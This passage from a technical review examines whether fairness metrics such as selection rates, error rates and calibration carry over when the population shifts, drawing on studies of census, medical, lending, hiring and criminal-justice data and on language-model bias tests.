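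Summaries that weight groups by size change when the groups' shares of the population change. With the bank's original selection rates of 0.50 and 0.32, the weighted variance of the rates is 0.0081 when the groups are equally large. If group 2 shrinks to a tenth of all applicants, the variance falls to 0.0029, although the bank treats applicants the same way as before. The overall selection rate and the average loss across all applicants also change, so a lender could report better overall accuracy just because a group whose outcomes are easier to predict has grown.

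The result holds only if the cut-off is fixed. New York's scoring rate uses the median of the whole sample as its cut-off, so when a high-scoring group grows, the median rises and every category's scoring rate can change. A hospital that always flags the riskiest 10% of patients has the same problem, because its cut-off depends on who else is in the hospital. The cut-off may also move when base rates shift. Our bank approves 580 people after group 1's base rate falls, compared with 820 before. If it lowers its cut-off to keep lending to 820, its TPR and FPR will change, and they may no longer be equal across groups.

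The auditor must also have measured the group. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) illustrates a change in group sizes with a group that is absent from the source population and present in the target, so no earlier value exists for it. Broad categories cause a milder version of this problem. A single figure for "Asian applicants" may change when the balance between people of Indian and Korean origin does. Because the auditor treats them as one group, this counts as a change within a group rather than a change in group sizes.

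### Mixed changes

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) concludes that most real shifts combine several of these changes. For example, a bank that expands into a poorer region may find that applicants have lower incomes, that people with the same income default more often because their jobs are less secure, and that one group makes up more of the population.

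*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicts flu from a patient's age group, exposure to the virus and temperature. Fairness is compared between children and adults. Clinics differ in the share of patients who are children. They also differ in whether a clinician takes the temperature or patients report their own, which changes what a given reading implies about flu. In simulations, a model that left out temperature kept its accuracy steady from clinic to clinic but violated equalized odds by more than the ordinary model did, so stable accuracy is poor evidence that a system is still fair.

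Sometimes one kind of change dominates. Chen and colleagues compared American census data on income across states and over time. Between states, features such as race and hours worked were far more likely to differ than the share of people earning over $50,000. Within states, that share was more likely than the features to have changed from 2014 to 2018. Covariate shift is therefore a reasonable first guess for a move between states, and base-rate shift for a change over time. These are only guesses, because knowing which variable changed doesn't establish that the relationship between features and income stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues treat both assumptions as approximate and warn that their separate bounds cannot simply be combined when both kinds of change occur.

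The table below gives the result for each family of metrics. If several changes happen together, a metric's value can be relied on only if it stays fixed under each of them. No family stays fixed under all of the first three changes, so an auditor who can't rule out any of the three needs new data from the target population.

| Family | Base-rate shift within groups | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Change only in group sizes |
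|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional: selection rate | Moves. Parity survives only if the change in p × (TPR − FPR) is equal across groups | Can move | Fixed | Fixed |
| Outcome-conditioned: TPR, FPR | Fixed | Can move | Can move | Fixed |
| Decision-conditioned: PPV, false omission rate | Moves. Parity survives only if base-rate odds change by the same factor in every group | Can move | Can move | Fixed |
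| Calibration within groups | Lost where the base rate changes | Safe only if the score equals the true probability given features and group | Generally lost | Fixed |
| Performance: accuracy, F1-score | Generally moves. Accuracy is fixed if TPR = 1 − FPR | Can move | Can move | Fixed |
| Performance: AUC within a group | Fixed | Can move | Can move | Fixed |
| Loss: average loss in a group | Generally moves | Can move | Can move | Fixed |
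| Any summary weighted by group size | Moves if the group values do | Moves if the group values do | Moves if the group values do | Can move |

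## What happened when metrics were checked in a second population

Researchers have mostly used existing data to study whether fairness metrics carry over. They train a model on one state's census records or one hospital's patient data, measure a gap between groups, and then measure the same gap in another place or a later year. Whether the result carries over depends partly on whether an auditor hopes to reuse the gap's size, its direction, or the finding that it falls within a set tolerance. A gap can stay the same size but start to favour a different group, or grow tenfold and still stay within the same tolerance.

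### Census records from other states

In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) simulated an auditor testing a Californian company's model with data only on people in another state. They trained a model on Californian census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, then considered audits that used each of the other 50 populations in the dataset. In California, the selection rates of men and women differed by 0.01. Gaps measured elsewhere differed from California's by about 0.13 on average. Because an absolute gap can't fall below zero, almost all of this error must be upward, so the average gap elsewhere was about 0.14.

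This must be because men, women or both had a different mix of features outside California. Sampling error is too small to explain it, since even a state with only 1,500 men and 1,500 women in the data would have a standard error below two percentage points. Concept shift can't explain it either, because selection rates don't depend on what people actually earn.

Pass/fail results carried over better than the metric values did. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.20, and only six populations (Idaho, Nebraska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Utah and Wyoming) would have led the auditor to fail a model that passes in California. But this tolerance is looser than the four-fifths rule they take it from, because a ratio of 0.80 matches a difference of 0.20 only if the highest selection rate is 100%. If the model selected 40% of men, the rule would allow a gap of eight points, so a gap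 of 14 points would fail the rule but fall within the tolerance.

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) assembled the dataset in *Retiring Adult* to replace a 1994 census extract that many fairness researchers were using. They had already found that moving a model from one state to another unpredictably changes its accuracy and the gaps between groups.

Researchers who used the older extract usually tested a model on a random part of the same data, which rules out any real change in the population. Stan and Rostami (2023), in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, deliberately trained and tested on different groups. In one case they trained on white people with more than 12 years of education and tested on non-white people with less than 12, so the share of high earners fell from 47% to 9%. An ordinary model's selection rates for men and women differed by 0.34 in the test group. Four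 established correction methods left gaps of 0.06 to 0.34.

When the target was people over 70 with little education, one correction method produced a gap of 1.00, meaning it selected everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. Another produced a gap of zero, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the true negative rate) was 0.50, which a model can achieve by giving everyone the same decision. These results show that a correction can fail under an extreme split, but not how often it would fail in an ordinary move to a new region.

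### Skin conditions and intensive care

Tests in medicine are more realistic. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to suggest a patient's skin condition from photographs, age and sex. The training data came from a service covering 17 American sites. The researchers then tested the model on other patients from that service, patients in Colombia, and patients at skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table gives the percentage of adults whose condition was among the model's top three suggestions.

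| Patients | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| Aged 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| Aged 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| Aged 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Largest gap between age groups | 1.1 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| Gap between women and men | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The American age gap is too small for the data to establish. With 194 to 619 patients in each age group, chance alone would produce a gap of about three points on average, even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. The Colombian groups are smaller, so chance would produce a gap of about five points there, but the 13-point gap is much too large to be explained by chance. In Australia and New Zealand, every age group has more than 1,400 patients, so sampling error hardly matters.

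The sex gap, by contrast, stayed small in all three populations. The gap between skin types also looked stable, at 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia. But the group with the darkest skin had only 53 American and 131 Colombian patients, so the similarity could be due to chance.

In the United States, overall accuracy was equal across age groups, but accuracy for particular conditions was not. For moles, the largest gap between age groups was 24 points there and 39 points in Australia and New Zealand. For another condition, the gap grew from 4 to 32 points, with the model doing better for older patients. A change in how common each condition was therefore can't be the whole explanation, although some of the American groups are small when divided by condition.

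Schrouff and colleagues ran a second test on intensive-care records from a single medical centre. They trained a model on patients in general units to predict who would stay more than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about seven points in both populations, but different age groups were at a disadvantage. The model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. An auditor who compared only the sizes of the gaps would miss this change and conclude that the metric had carried over.

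### Testing what kind of change occurred

To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues first drew a causal graph for each task. In the skin example, age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and all three affect the photographs. They then tested each part of the graph separately. To test whether people of the same age and sex have the same conditions in two countries, for instance, they:

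1. trained a classifier to guess from age and sex alone which dataset a patient came from;
2. used its guesses to weight the patients, so that age and sex had the same distribution in both datasets;
3. compared the weighted frequency of each condition;
4. repeated this on random resamples and combined the results into a p-value.

Photographs are too complex to compare directly, so the comparison used the outputs of a model that predicts the condition from the photograph. The table gives the results.

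| | United States to Colombia | United States to Australia and New Zealand | General to cardiac units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | median age 40 to 44, similar sex mix | median age 40 to 58, women 62% to 47% | older, men 50% to 65% |
| Outcome, given its causes | 3 of 27 categories of condition differ | 25 of 27 differ | no difference detected |
| Features, given their causes | photographs differ | photographs differ | 5 of 30 other illnesses differ, as do treatments |

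Each move therefore combined several changes, so the guarantees that assume only one kind of change did not apply. In the skin data, both the base rates and the appearance of people with a given condition changed. The number of photographs also differed. Among women over 65 with one condition, the median was three per patient in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

The tests performed well when Schrouff and colleagues knew the right answer. When they compared the American data with itself, 2% to 8.5% of the tests of the conditions gave false alarms, against an intended 5%. When they removed some younger acne patients, the tests detected the changes in age and acne but no change in the photographs.

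A negative result is harder to interpret. The tests compare averages, so they can miss other differences, and they have little power in small samples. They also can't detect differences in unrecorded variables. The intensive care data, for example, did not include the reason for admission, which probably affects nearly every other variable.

Correcting a fairness gap before moving a model can widen the gap in the new population. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive-care predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. The gap in error rates fell to almost zero in the general units (the source population) but rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units (the target population). The largest accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but it was 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

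### Do fairer models stay fairer?

A hospital might be able to choose between models without knowing the exact gaps between groups at its own site, if the models with the smallest gaps elsewhere also have the smallest gaps there. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on images from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For three diseases, they measured the gap in the false negative rate. For the label "no finding", they used the false positive rate, because a false positive there means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong.

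The models with the best overall AUC in Boston also tended to have the best AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of a task and a way of grouping patients, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the fairness gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five of them and weakly positive in three more. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the models with the smallest age gaps in Boston almost always had the smallest age gaps elsewhere. But for detecting a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, the models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

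Even a correlation of 0.98 only means that the models keep roughly the same order, and it would be unchanged if every gap doubled. Yang and colleagues also chose a new cut-off for each dataset, the one that gave the highest F1-score. Their results therefore combine the effects of a new population and a new cut-off, and we can't tell from them how well the error rates would have held up at a fixed cut-off. Separating the two effects matters because base rates varied so much. A collapsed lung appeared in 3.4% of the Boston images, 8.7% of the Californian ones and 0.3% of the Spanish ones.

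In one example, a model trained in California to recognise X-rays with no disease had nearly equal false positive rates for women and men, with a difference of 0.1 points. In Boston the difference was 3.2 points, because the rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. An auditor who looked only at the difference would miss that the model had become worse for both groups.

Yang and colleagues got smaller target gaps, on average over 42 combinations of target dataset, task and grouping, by choosing models whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race than by choosing the model with the smallest source gap. This result is plausible because a model that uses race as a shortcut for disease depends on a link between the two that may differ at another hospital. But the p-values of less than 10⁻⁹⁰ overstate the evidence. They seem to come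 from comparing 1,000 resamples of the results, and researchers can make such a p-value smaller by drawing more resamples.

### The same hospitals ten years later

A metric can also change over time when a model stays in the same setting. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied models in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained the models on 2013 operations to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on almost 1.6 million operations. They also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its calibration for the whole population deteriorated.

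| Outcome | Accuracy for women minus accuracy for men in 2013 | Gap by 2023, original model | Effect of recalibrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5 points | wider | widened less |
| Readmission | 9.6 points | wider | returned close to its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | wider | no clear effect |

More than 90% of patients had none of these outcomes, so accuracy here is almost the same as the true negative rate. The widening gaps mean false alarms grew faster among men than among women. A pure base-rate shift within groups would not cause this at a fixed cut-off. Covariate shift is more likely, since patients after 2013 had more chronic illness, which would push more people above the cut-off. The share with heart failure, for example, rose from 9.9% in 2013 to 12.3% over the following decade. Davis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

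Some gaps stayed stable. Accuracy at predicting readmission fell more than accuracy at predicting the other outcomes, but it fell about equally for black and white patients. Accuracy at predicting pneumonia fell faster for black patients, which opened a gap that recalibration didn't close.

The pneumonia model's calibration gap moved in the opposite direction. It narrowed because calibration error grew for men and stayed steady for women, who had started with the larger error. Recalibrating the model helped men more than women and restored the gap. An auditor who monitored only the gap would have thought the model was improving when its calibration got worse, and would have counted the recalibration as a setback.

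Women made up about 9% of the patients, or about 3,700 operations per quarter. That is enough to estimate accuracy well, but the death rate was below 1%, so there were fewer than 40 deaths per quarter for estimating the TPR. In the 2013 test data, the 95% interval for the difference in the mortality model's TPR ran from −22 to +21 points. The accuracy trends are much more reliable because they use data from far more people over 39 quarters, although Davis and colleagues tested many trends and used a stricter significance level of 0.01 instead of formally correcting for multiple tests.

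### A shrinking gap at an employment agency

Barcelona's public employment agency uses a commercial platform to find candidates for employers, and its staff then draw up shortlists. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Between 2017 and 2022 the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3, so an audit in the first year would have given a very different impression of the agency from one in the last.

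The gap fell partly because the overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. If there were equal numbers of men and women, the 2017 figures imply rates of roughly 21% and 15%, a ratio of 0.69. Halving both rates would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points without changing the ratio. The gap actually fell to 1.3 points, which raised the ratio to about 0.87. The groups therefore became more equal by both measures, but by less than the fall in the gap suggests.

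Chance is unlikely to explain the change in the gap, given tens of thousands of pairings a year, although the same person can appear many times and 24% of records lack gender. The causes are unknown, since the candidates, vacancies, staff and platform could all have changed over the five years, and the data don't include qualifications. This is good evidence that a gap can change in a working system, but it doesn't show how the gap in a fixed system would change with a new population.

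The audit also found that the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time ones. By salary, it was 1.01 for the lowest-paid jobs, 0.79 in the middle band and 0.83 at the top. If the agency received more full-time vacancies, its overall ratio could fall even if staff treated candidates for each kind of job as before.

Results for small groups need more caution. The agency shortlisted 10 of the 285 pairings involving non-binary candidates (3.5%), compared with 11.9% of those involving men. Galdón-Clavell confirms with an exact test that a gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but the ratio of the two rates, 0.295, is too imprecise to compare with next year's.

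### Reversals caused by measurement

A metric or correction sometimes appears to fail because of how it was measured. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a Fairlearn tool that gives each group its own cut-off. The eight settings included criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education, though two used the same law-school records. The tool reduced the gap in selection rates in only nine of the 14 combinations of model and setting where the gap was originally above 0.20, and increased it in three of the four where it was originally below 0.05.

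Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from the COMPAS and census data. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and those eight people could determine the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The reported gaps of 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571 equal 6/7, 5/7 and 4/7 to three decimal places. Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups with at least 30 people in the test data.

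| Data and model | All groups: before and after | Groups of 30 or more: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Census, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Census, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
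| Census, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

The tool now narrows the gap in all six rows, which raises the overall count to 13 of 14. For COMPAS, this required leaving out only 8 of 1,235 people. Those eight are too few to judge whether the tool treats them well.

The last failure had a different cause and involved no change in population, since all the pupils came from one dataset. A random forest had practically memorised the records of the pupils it was trained on, and the tool chose its cut-offs using those records. On new pupils the gap between girls and boys rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the cut-offs on records that the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.007. Neither of the last two figures is precise. If the test set was a fifth of the 395 pupils, as it was for the larger datasets, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.11.

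The small gaps that grew did so partly because they were measured as differences rather than ratios. In data on agricultural loans, the tool raised the share of borrowers one model predicted would default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, depending on the type of business. The largest difference between business types grew from 0.009 to 0.031, which counts as a failure, but the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved closer to 1, from 0.65 to 1.04, which looks like a success. The more serious problem is that the model now predicted far too many defaults for every type of business, since only about 5% of borrowers defaulted.

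### Monitoring a simulated shift

If gaps can change after deployment, an organisation could keep measuring them. Narla tested a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up small excesses over time instead of judging each measurement separately. With a tolerance of 0.10 and a further margin of 0.01, the standard rule is:

new total = old total + gap − 0.11, or zero if that is negative

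The monitor raises an alert when the total passes 0.10. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 at each step and triggers an alert at the third step, while a steady gap of 0.12 takes 11 steps to trigger one.

Narla created the shift artificially by moving each model's gap linearly 60% of the way back to its original value after the tool had set separate cut-offs. Nine of the 21 combinations of model and setting triggered an alert within two steps of deployment, because the tool had never brought their gaps below 0.10. Another five passed at first but triggered an alert seven or eight steps into the shift, and the other seven never triggered one.

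Most of those seven gaps stayed small, but one, for a model of pupils' results, grew from 0.01 to about 0.13. This was above the tolerance, but too little excess accumulated to trigger an alert before the simulation ended. The rule that prevents alerts for brief fluctuations also delays them for modest breaches.

The simulation also left out sampling error, which would be the main difficulty in practice. If the monitor sampled 100 new people from each of ten groups at every step, and the true selection rate was 50% in every group, it would typically raise a false alarm within about three steps. Anyone designing such a monitor needs to know how long it runs between false alarms as well as how quickly it detects a real change. *KAISEN* (2026) reports both figures for a CUSUM monitor of equalized odds in clinical risk models, but describes the work as an initial probe that is far from a validated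 tool.

### Bias scores for language models

For language models, the second population is often a new set of tasks instead of a new set of people. Developers commonly measure bias with short, artificial tests, and the scores may or may not predict gaps between groups in ordinary use.

In an early study of this kind, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) compared bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with bias in systems built on them. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation that held for every task and language.

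Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about newer models. Standard tests of gender bias measure how a model continues a short sentence about someone's occupation. The researchers adapted three metrics from these tests to longer, more realistic texts: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Scores on the short tests had no significant correlation with scores on the longer texts. Using the short tests to pick the model that would be least biased on the longer texts worked no better than chance.

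A missing correlation is weaker evidence than a measured change in a gap, particularly when a study compares only a few models and could miss a moderate correlation. Both studies also predate the models companies were using in late 2026. The studies give a developer little reason to substitute a short test for measuring gaps in the intended task, but they don't show how large those gaps are in current models.

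## When the metric or its tolerance is wrong for the new population

A metric or its tolerance can be unsuitable for a new population even if the metric's value stays the same. The tolerance may no longer separate fair systems from unfair ones, or the metric may no longer measure the unfairness it was chosen to detect. Suppose a recruitment tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 by race in both the United States and India. An auditor could report that it passed in both countries without having measured its results by caste, which divides job applicants in India.

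### Why a fair system doesn't score zero

The clearest evidence on borrowed tolerances comes from Jafta and colleagues, whose spatial measure of similar individuals is not a standard group metric. To compute it, an auditor:

1. removes from each person's recorded qualifications the part that their location explains;
2. pairs people whose remaining qualifications are similar;
3. finds the pairs in which only one person got the bad outcome, and that person lives where more residents belong to the protected group;
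4. adds up these pairs, giving more weight to closer matches and to larger differences between the two areas' shares of protected residents, then divides by the total similarity weight of all pairs.

Suppose a fair lender refuses a random 20% of equally qualified applicants. In any pair of these applicants, there is a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance that it refuses the one from the area with more protected residents and approves the other. The opposite result is just as likely, but the measure doesn't subtract it, so the expected score is 0.16 times the typical difference between the two areas' shares of protected residents. The fair lender would score 0.08 in a segregated city where that difference is 0.50, and 0.016 in a mixed city where it is 0.10. A threshold of 0.05 would flag the fair lender in the segregated city, but would flag a lender in the mixed city only if that 0.16 chance more than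 tripled.

Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 people, so they knew which systems were fair. They set a single threshold that 5% of fair cities would exceed, using cities where outcomes depended only on qualifications. They then applied it to cities where outcomes also clustered geographically for reasons unrelated to the protected group, such as local labour markets. For comparison, they gave each of these cities its own threshold by fitting a model of a fair system to the city's data and simulating outcomes from the model many times.

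| Systems flagged | Borrowed threshold | City's own threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, if the auditor knows the group's geography and true qualifications | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Unfair, if the auditor knows them | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Fair, if the auditor has to estimate them | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair, if the auditor has to estimate them | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The clustering barely changed the average score of a fair system, which rose from 0.0424 to 0.0439. But the clusters happened to overlap with the protected group's areas in some cities but not others, so a fair system's score varied much more from city to city. More data within each city doesn't remove this variation. In the version where the auditor knows the true values, raising the number of people from 400 to 1,600 reduced the share of fair cities flagged only from 25.0% to 17.8%.

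Two of the simulated cities, which Jafta and colleagues picked to illustrate the problem, show that no single threshold would have worked for both.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441, so flagged | 0.0441, so cleared |
| Own threshold | 0.0508, so cleared | 0.0396, so flagged |

Local thresholds caught fewer unfair systems than the borrowed threshold, but the comparison favors the borrowed one, because a threshold that flags more cities of every kind will also catch more unfair ones. The more serious problem is that the realistic audit caught only 22.4% of unfair systems even with the right threshold. Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence of fairness, as Jafta and colleagues acknowledge.

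Sampling error, the reason behind these percentages, also inflates absolute gaps in standard group metrics, so a tolerance that suits two large groups will be too strict for fifty small ones. But the percentages don't measure how often a borrowed tolerance would mislead an auditor who uses one of those metrics.

### Should selection rates follow base rates?

A perfectly accurate system can fail the four-fifths rule, and whether it does can change with the population. Biswas and Mukherjee (2019), in *Fairness Through the Lens of Proportional Equality*, give the example of two groups with base rates of 60% and 80%. A perfect system's ratio of selection rates would be 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. If the first group's base rate rose to 70%, the ratio would be 0.875 and the system would pass.

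They propose replacing the fixed 0.80 with the ratio of the groups' current base rates. Their metric, proportional equality, is the absolute value of

(p₂ / p₁) − (s₂ / s₁)

where p is a group's base rate and s is its selection rate. It is zero for any perfect system. It can also show when a system is holding an old gap against a group that has caught up. If base rates were once 20% and 70% and are now 60% and 70%, a system that still selects at the old rates has a selection ratio of 0.29 against a base-rate ratio of 0.86.

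For our bank, the base-rate ratio is 0.40 and the selection ratio is 0.64, so by this metric the bank approves too many people in group 2. To match the base rates while approving 500 people in group 1, it would have to approve 200 people in group 2 instead of 320. Some of the 120 people it would then reject would probably have repaid, so group 2's TPR would fall below group 1's. The formula for selection rates implies that any system with equal error rates and unequal base rates violates proportional equality unless its FPR is zero.

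Proportional equality also ignores who gets selected. If the bank refused all 200 repayers in group 2 and lent to 200 defaulters instead, the selection ratio would be exactly 0.40. Biswas and Mukherjee (*Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, 2020) add a second metric, the difference between the base rate and the selection rate within each group. The bank would get a perfect zero on that too, so Biswas and Mukherjee are right to recommend reporting it alongside accuracy and error rates. In their tests on COMPAS data, the method that did best on proportional equality had a false positive rate above 90% for both races.

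The same tests show that following recorded base rates is risky. Between defendants screened in 2013 and those screened in 2014, the recorded rate of reoffending rose from 33% to 64% for white defendants and from 49% to 71% for black defendants. An ordinary model trained on the 2013 data predicted that 28% of white and 54% of black defendants in the 2014 data would reoffend. Biswas and Mukherjee's method, which estimates the new base rates and adapts to them, predicted 61% and 62%. This improved proportional equality, but among white defendants who did not reoffend, the share labelled as likely reoffenders rose from 13% to 46%. The mistake that inflated the overall rate of new arrests was in this same ProPublica data, so the recorded rate for white defendants probably nearly doubled in one year more because of how the file was put together than because of how people behaved, and if so, the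 method adapted to an error in the records.

Base rates may also be a poor target if they reflect injustice. Suppose the firm's managers, who underrate women's work, give good ratings to 40% of men but only 20% of women. Proportional equality would then require the firm to select men at twice the rate of women. If the firm had instead denied women training, the ratings could be accurate, but the metric would still carry the effects of that denial into the next decision. Proportional equality is therefore least useful in hiring and policing, and most useful where the outcome is hard to dispute and the complaint is not about its causes, as with some diseases.

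### Correcting a system with records of biased decisions

Past decisions also determine whose outcomes are known. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies what happens when engineers equalize a metric among the people past decision-makers selected, then apply the system to everyone. The paper calls the gap that remains "residual unfairness".

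In an invented example, two groups each have 200 applicants who would repay, with the same distribution of scores in both groups. Past loan officers lent to all 200 in group 1, but in group 2 they refused everyone who scored 50.

| People who would repay | Score 90 | Score 70 | Score 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, in each group | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Past borrowers in group 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
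| Past borrowers in group 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A single cut-off of 60 would give both groups a TPR of 0.50 among all applicants. But an engineer who sees only past borrowers would calculate a TPR of 0.50 for group 1 and 1.00 for group 2, and conclude that the system favours group 2. Raising group 2's cut-off to 80 lowers its TPR among past borrowers to 0.50, which matches group 1's. When the bank applies these cut-offs to all applicants, group 1's TPR is 0.50 and group 2's is 0.25, so the correction has disadvantaged the group that the loan officers had already treated more harshly.

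Kallus and Zhou describe such groups as having received less "benefit of the doubt". They prove that if past screening made one group's known positive cases look better than that group's positive cases as a whole, and had the opposite effect or no effect on the other group, equalizing TPRs on the records can never favour the first group and will sometimes harm it. Because lenders usually prefer high scorers in every group, Kallus and Zhou also prove a weaker version for screening that distorts both groups' records but one group's more. In their simulated loan data, any correction that equalized TPRs among past borrowers at a value between 0.58 and 0.95 left the disadvantaged group worse off among all applicants.

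They then trained a model on New York's stop-and-frisk records to predict whether a search would find a weapon. They chose cut-offs so that the model would wrongly target the same share of innocent people in each racial group. The table compares the people police had stopped with estimates for the whole city.

| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Among people stopped | Estimate for the whole city |
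|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

Equalizing both error rates instead narrowed the range in the city only slightly, to between 15% and 22%.

The city figures are less certain than the theory. Police keep no records of people they don't stop, so Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match the city's population by race and precinct. They assume that, within each race and precinct, residents in general would have the same other recorded details as people who were stopped. But those details include the officer's reasons for suspicion, and most residents would never have given an officer any. The estimates therefore show that the gap can reappear when the population changes, but they don't reliably measure how large it would be in New York.

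### Groups, outcomes and norms that don't translate

A fairness metric also needs the right groups and a sensible outcome, and both can change between countries. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and examined AI systems used in India. The groups they consider at risk include castes, religious minorities, women, the poor, people with disabilities and people from north-east India. Dalits, who face the most severe caste discrimination, make up about 17% of the population.

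These groups are hard to identify in Indian data. Surnames often reveal caste or religion, but researchers had no large public dataset of Indian names like the one from the US census. American analysts often infer race from postcodes, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Other clues mean different things in different parts of the country. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a village.

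The records may also describe the wrong person. Women often borrow phones, and male heads of household sometimes answer surveys on their behalf. One interviewee had found women taking out loans in male relatives' names because they expected credit scores to be biased against women. The women repaid these loans, but a lender's records would attribute the repayments to men. An auditor using such records could calculate the TPR by sex correctly and still get the wrong figure for both sexes.

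The outcomes used to calculate error rates raise similar problems. Some lending apps judged credit risk partly by whether people could repay within 30 days, so a borrower who would reliably repay over a year might count as a bad risk. Apps that map unsafe areas relied on reports from mostly middle-class users, who tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as dangerous. Equal error rates against such reports would show only that the app reproduces the users' judgements equally well everywhere.

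Laws differ too. India's constitution provides for "reservations", which are quotas in areas such as university admissions for Dalits, Adivasis (indigenous peoples) and other groups. Depending on the policy, they cover between 30% and 80% of places. A university often needs a lower cut-off to fill its reserved places, which can produce unequal TPRs. An auditor who used equality of opportunity as the fairness criterion could therefore flag a university for complying with Indian law. In the United States, an employer cannot legally use different cut-offs by race on a test.

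A feature can also be legitimate for one type of decision but not for another. Jafta and colleagues accept location as a reason to charge more for flood insurance, because some places flood more, but not as a reason to lower the credit score of someone in a poor neighbourhood.

Local data don't always solve these problems. For example, a company supplying facial recognition to police in eight Indian states retrained a Western system on photographs of Indian film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting a model's outputs to India can be superficial if the people it harms have no way to challenge it. Their interviews are good evidence of how a metric can fail, but not of how often. Some details, such as half the population lacking internet access, date from around 2020.

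### Fair by sex, unfair by race

A system that treats women and men equally may still treat other groups unequally. For example, a bank might approve 80% of creditworthy white applicants and 40% of creditworthy black applicants, with no difference between the sexes within either race. Its TPR would then be 40 points lower for black applicants than for white applicants, but the same for women and men as long as creditworthy women and men have the same racial mix.

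Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, treat a move from one attribute to another, such as from sex to race, as a change of population. They prove an upper limit on the new FPR gap, which equals the old gap plus terms that grow as the old and new groups become less alike. To keep those terms small in the move from sex to race, men might have to resemble white people, and women non-white people, among those with a negative outcome. Equalized odds would require the same match among those with a positive outcome. In a synthetic example where the smaller group's positive and negative cases swapped places, the FPR was close to 0% for one group and close to 100% for the other.

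The result was milder on real data. Training a model on census data to reduce the FPR gap between women and men also reduced the gap between white and non-white people, to as little as 0.038. On COMPAS data, the racial gap fell to as little as 0.027. These are the smallest gaps Schumann and colleagues achieved across many settings of the training penalty, so an engineer without data on race might do worse.

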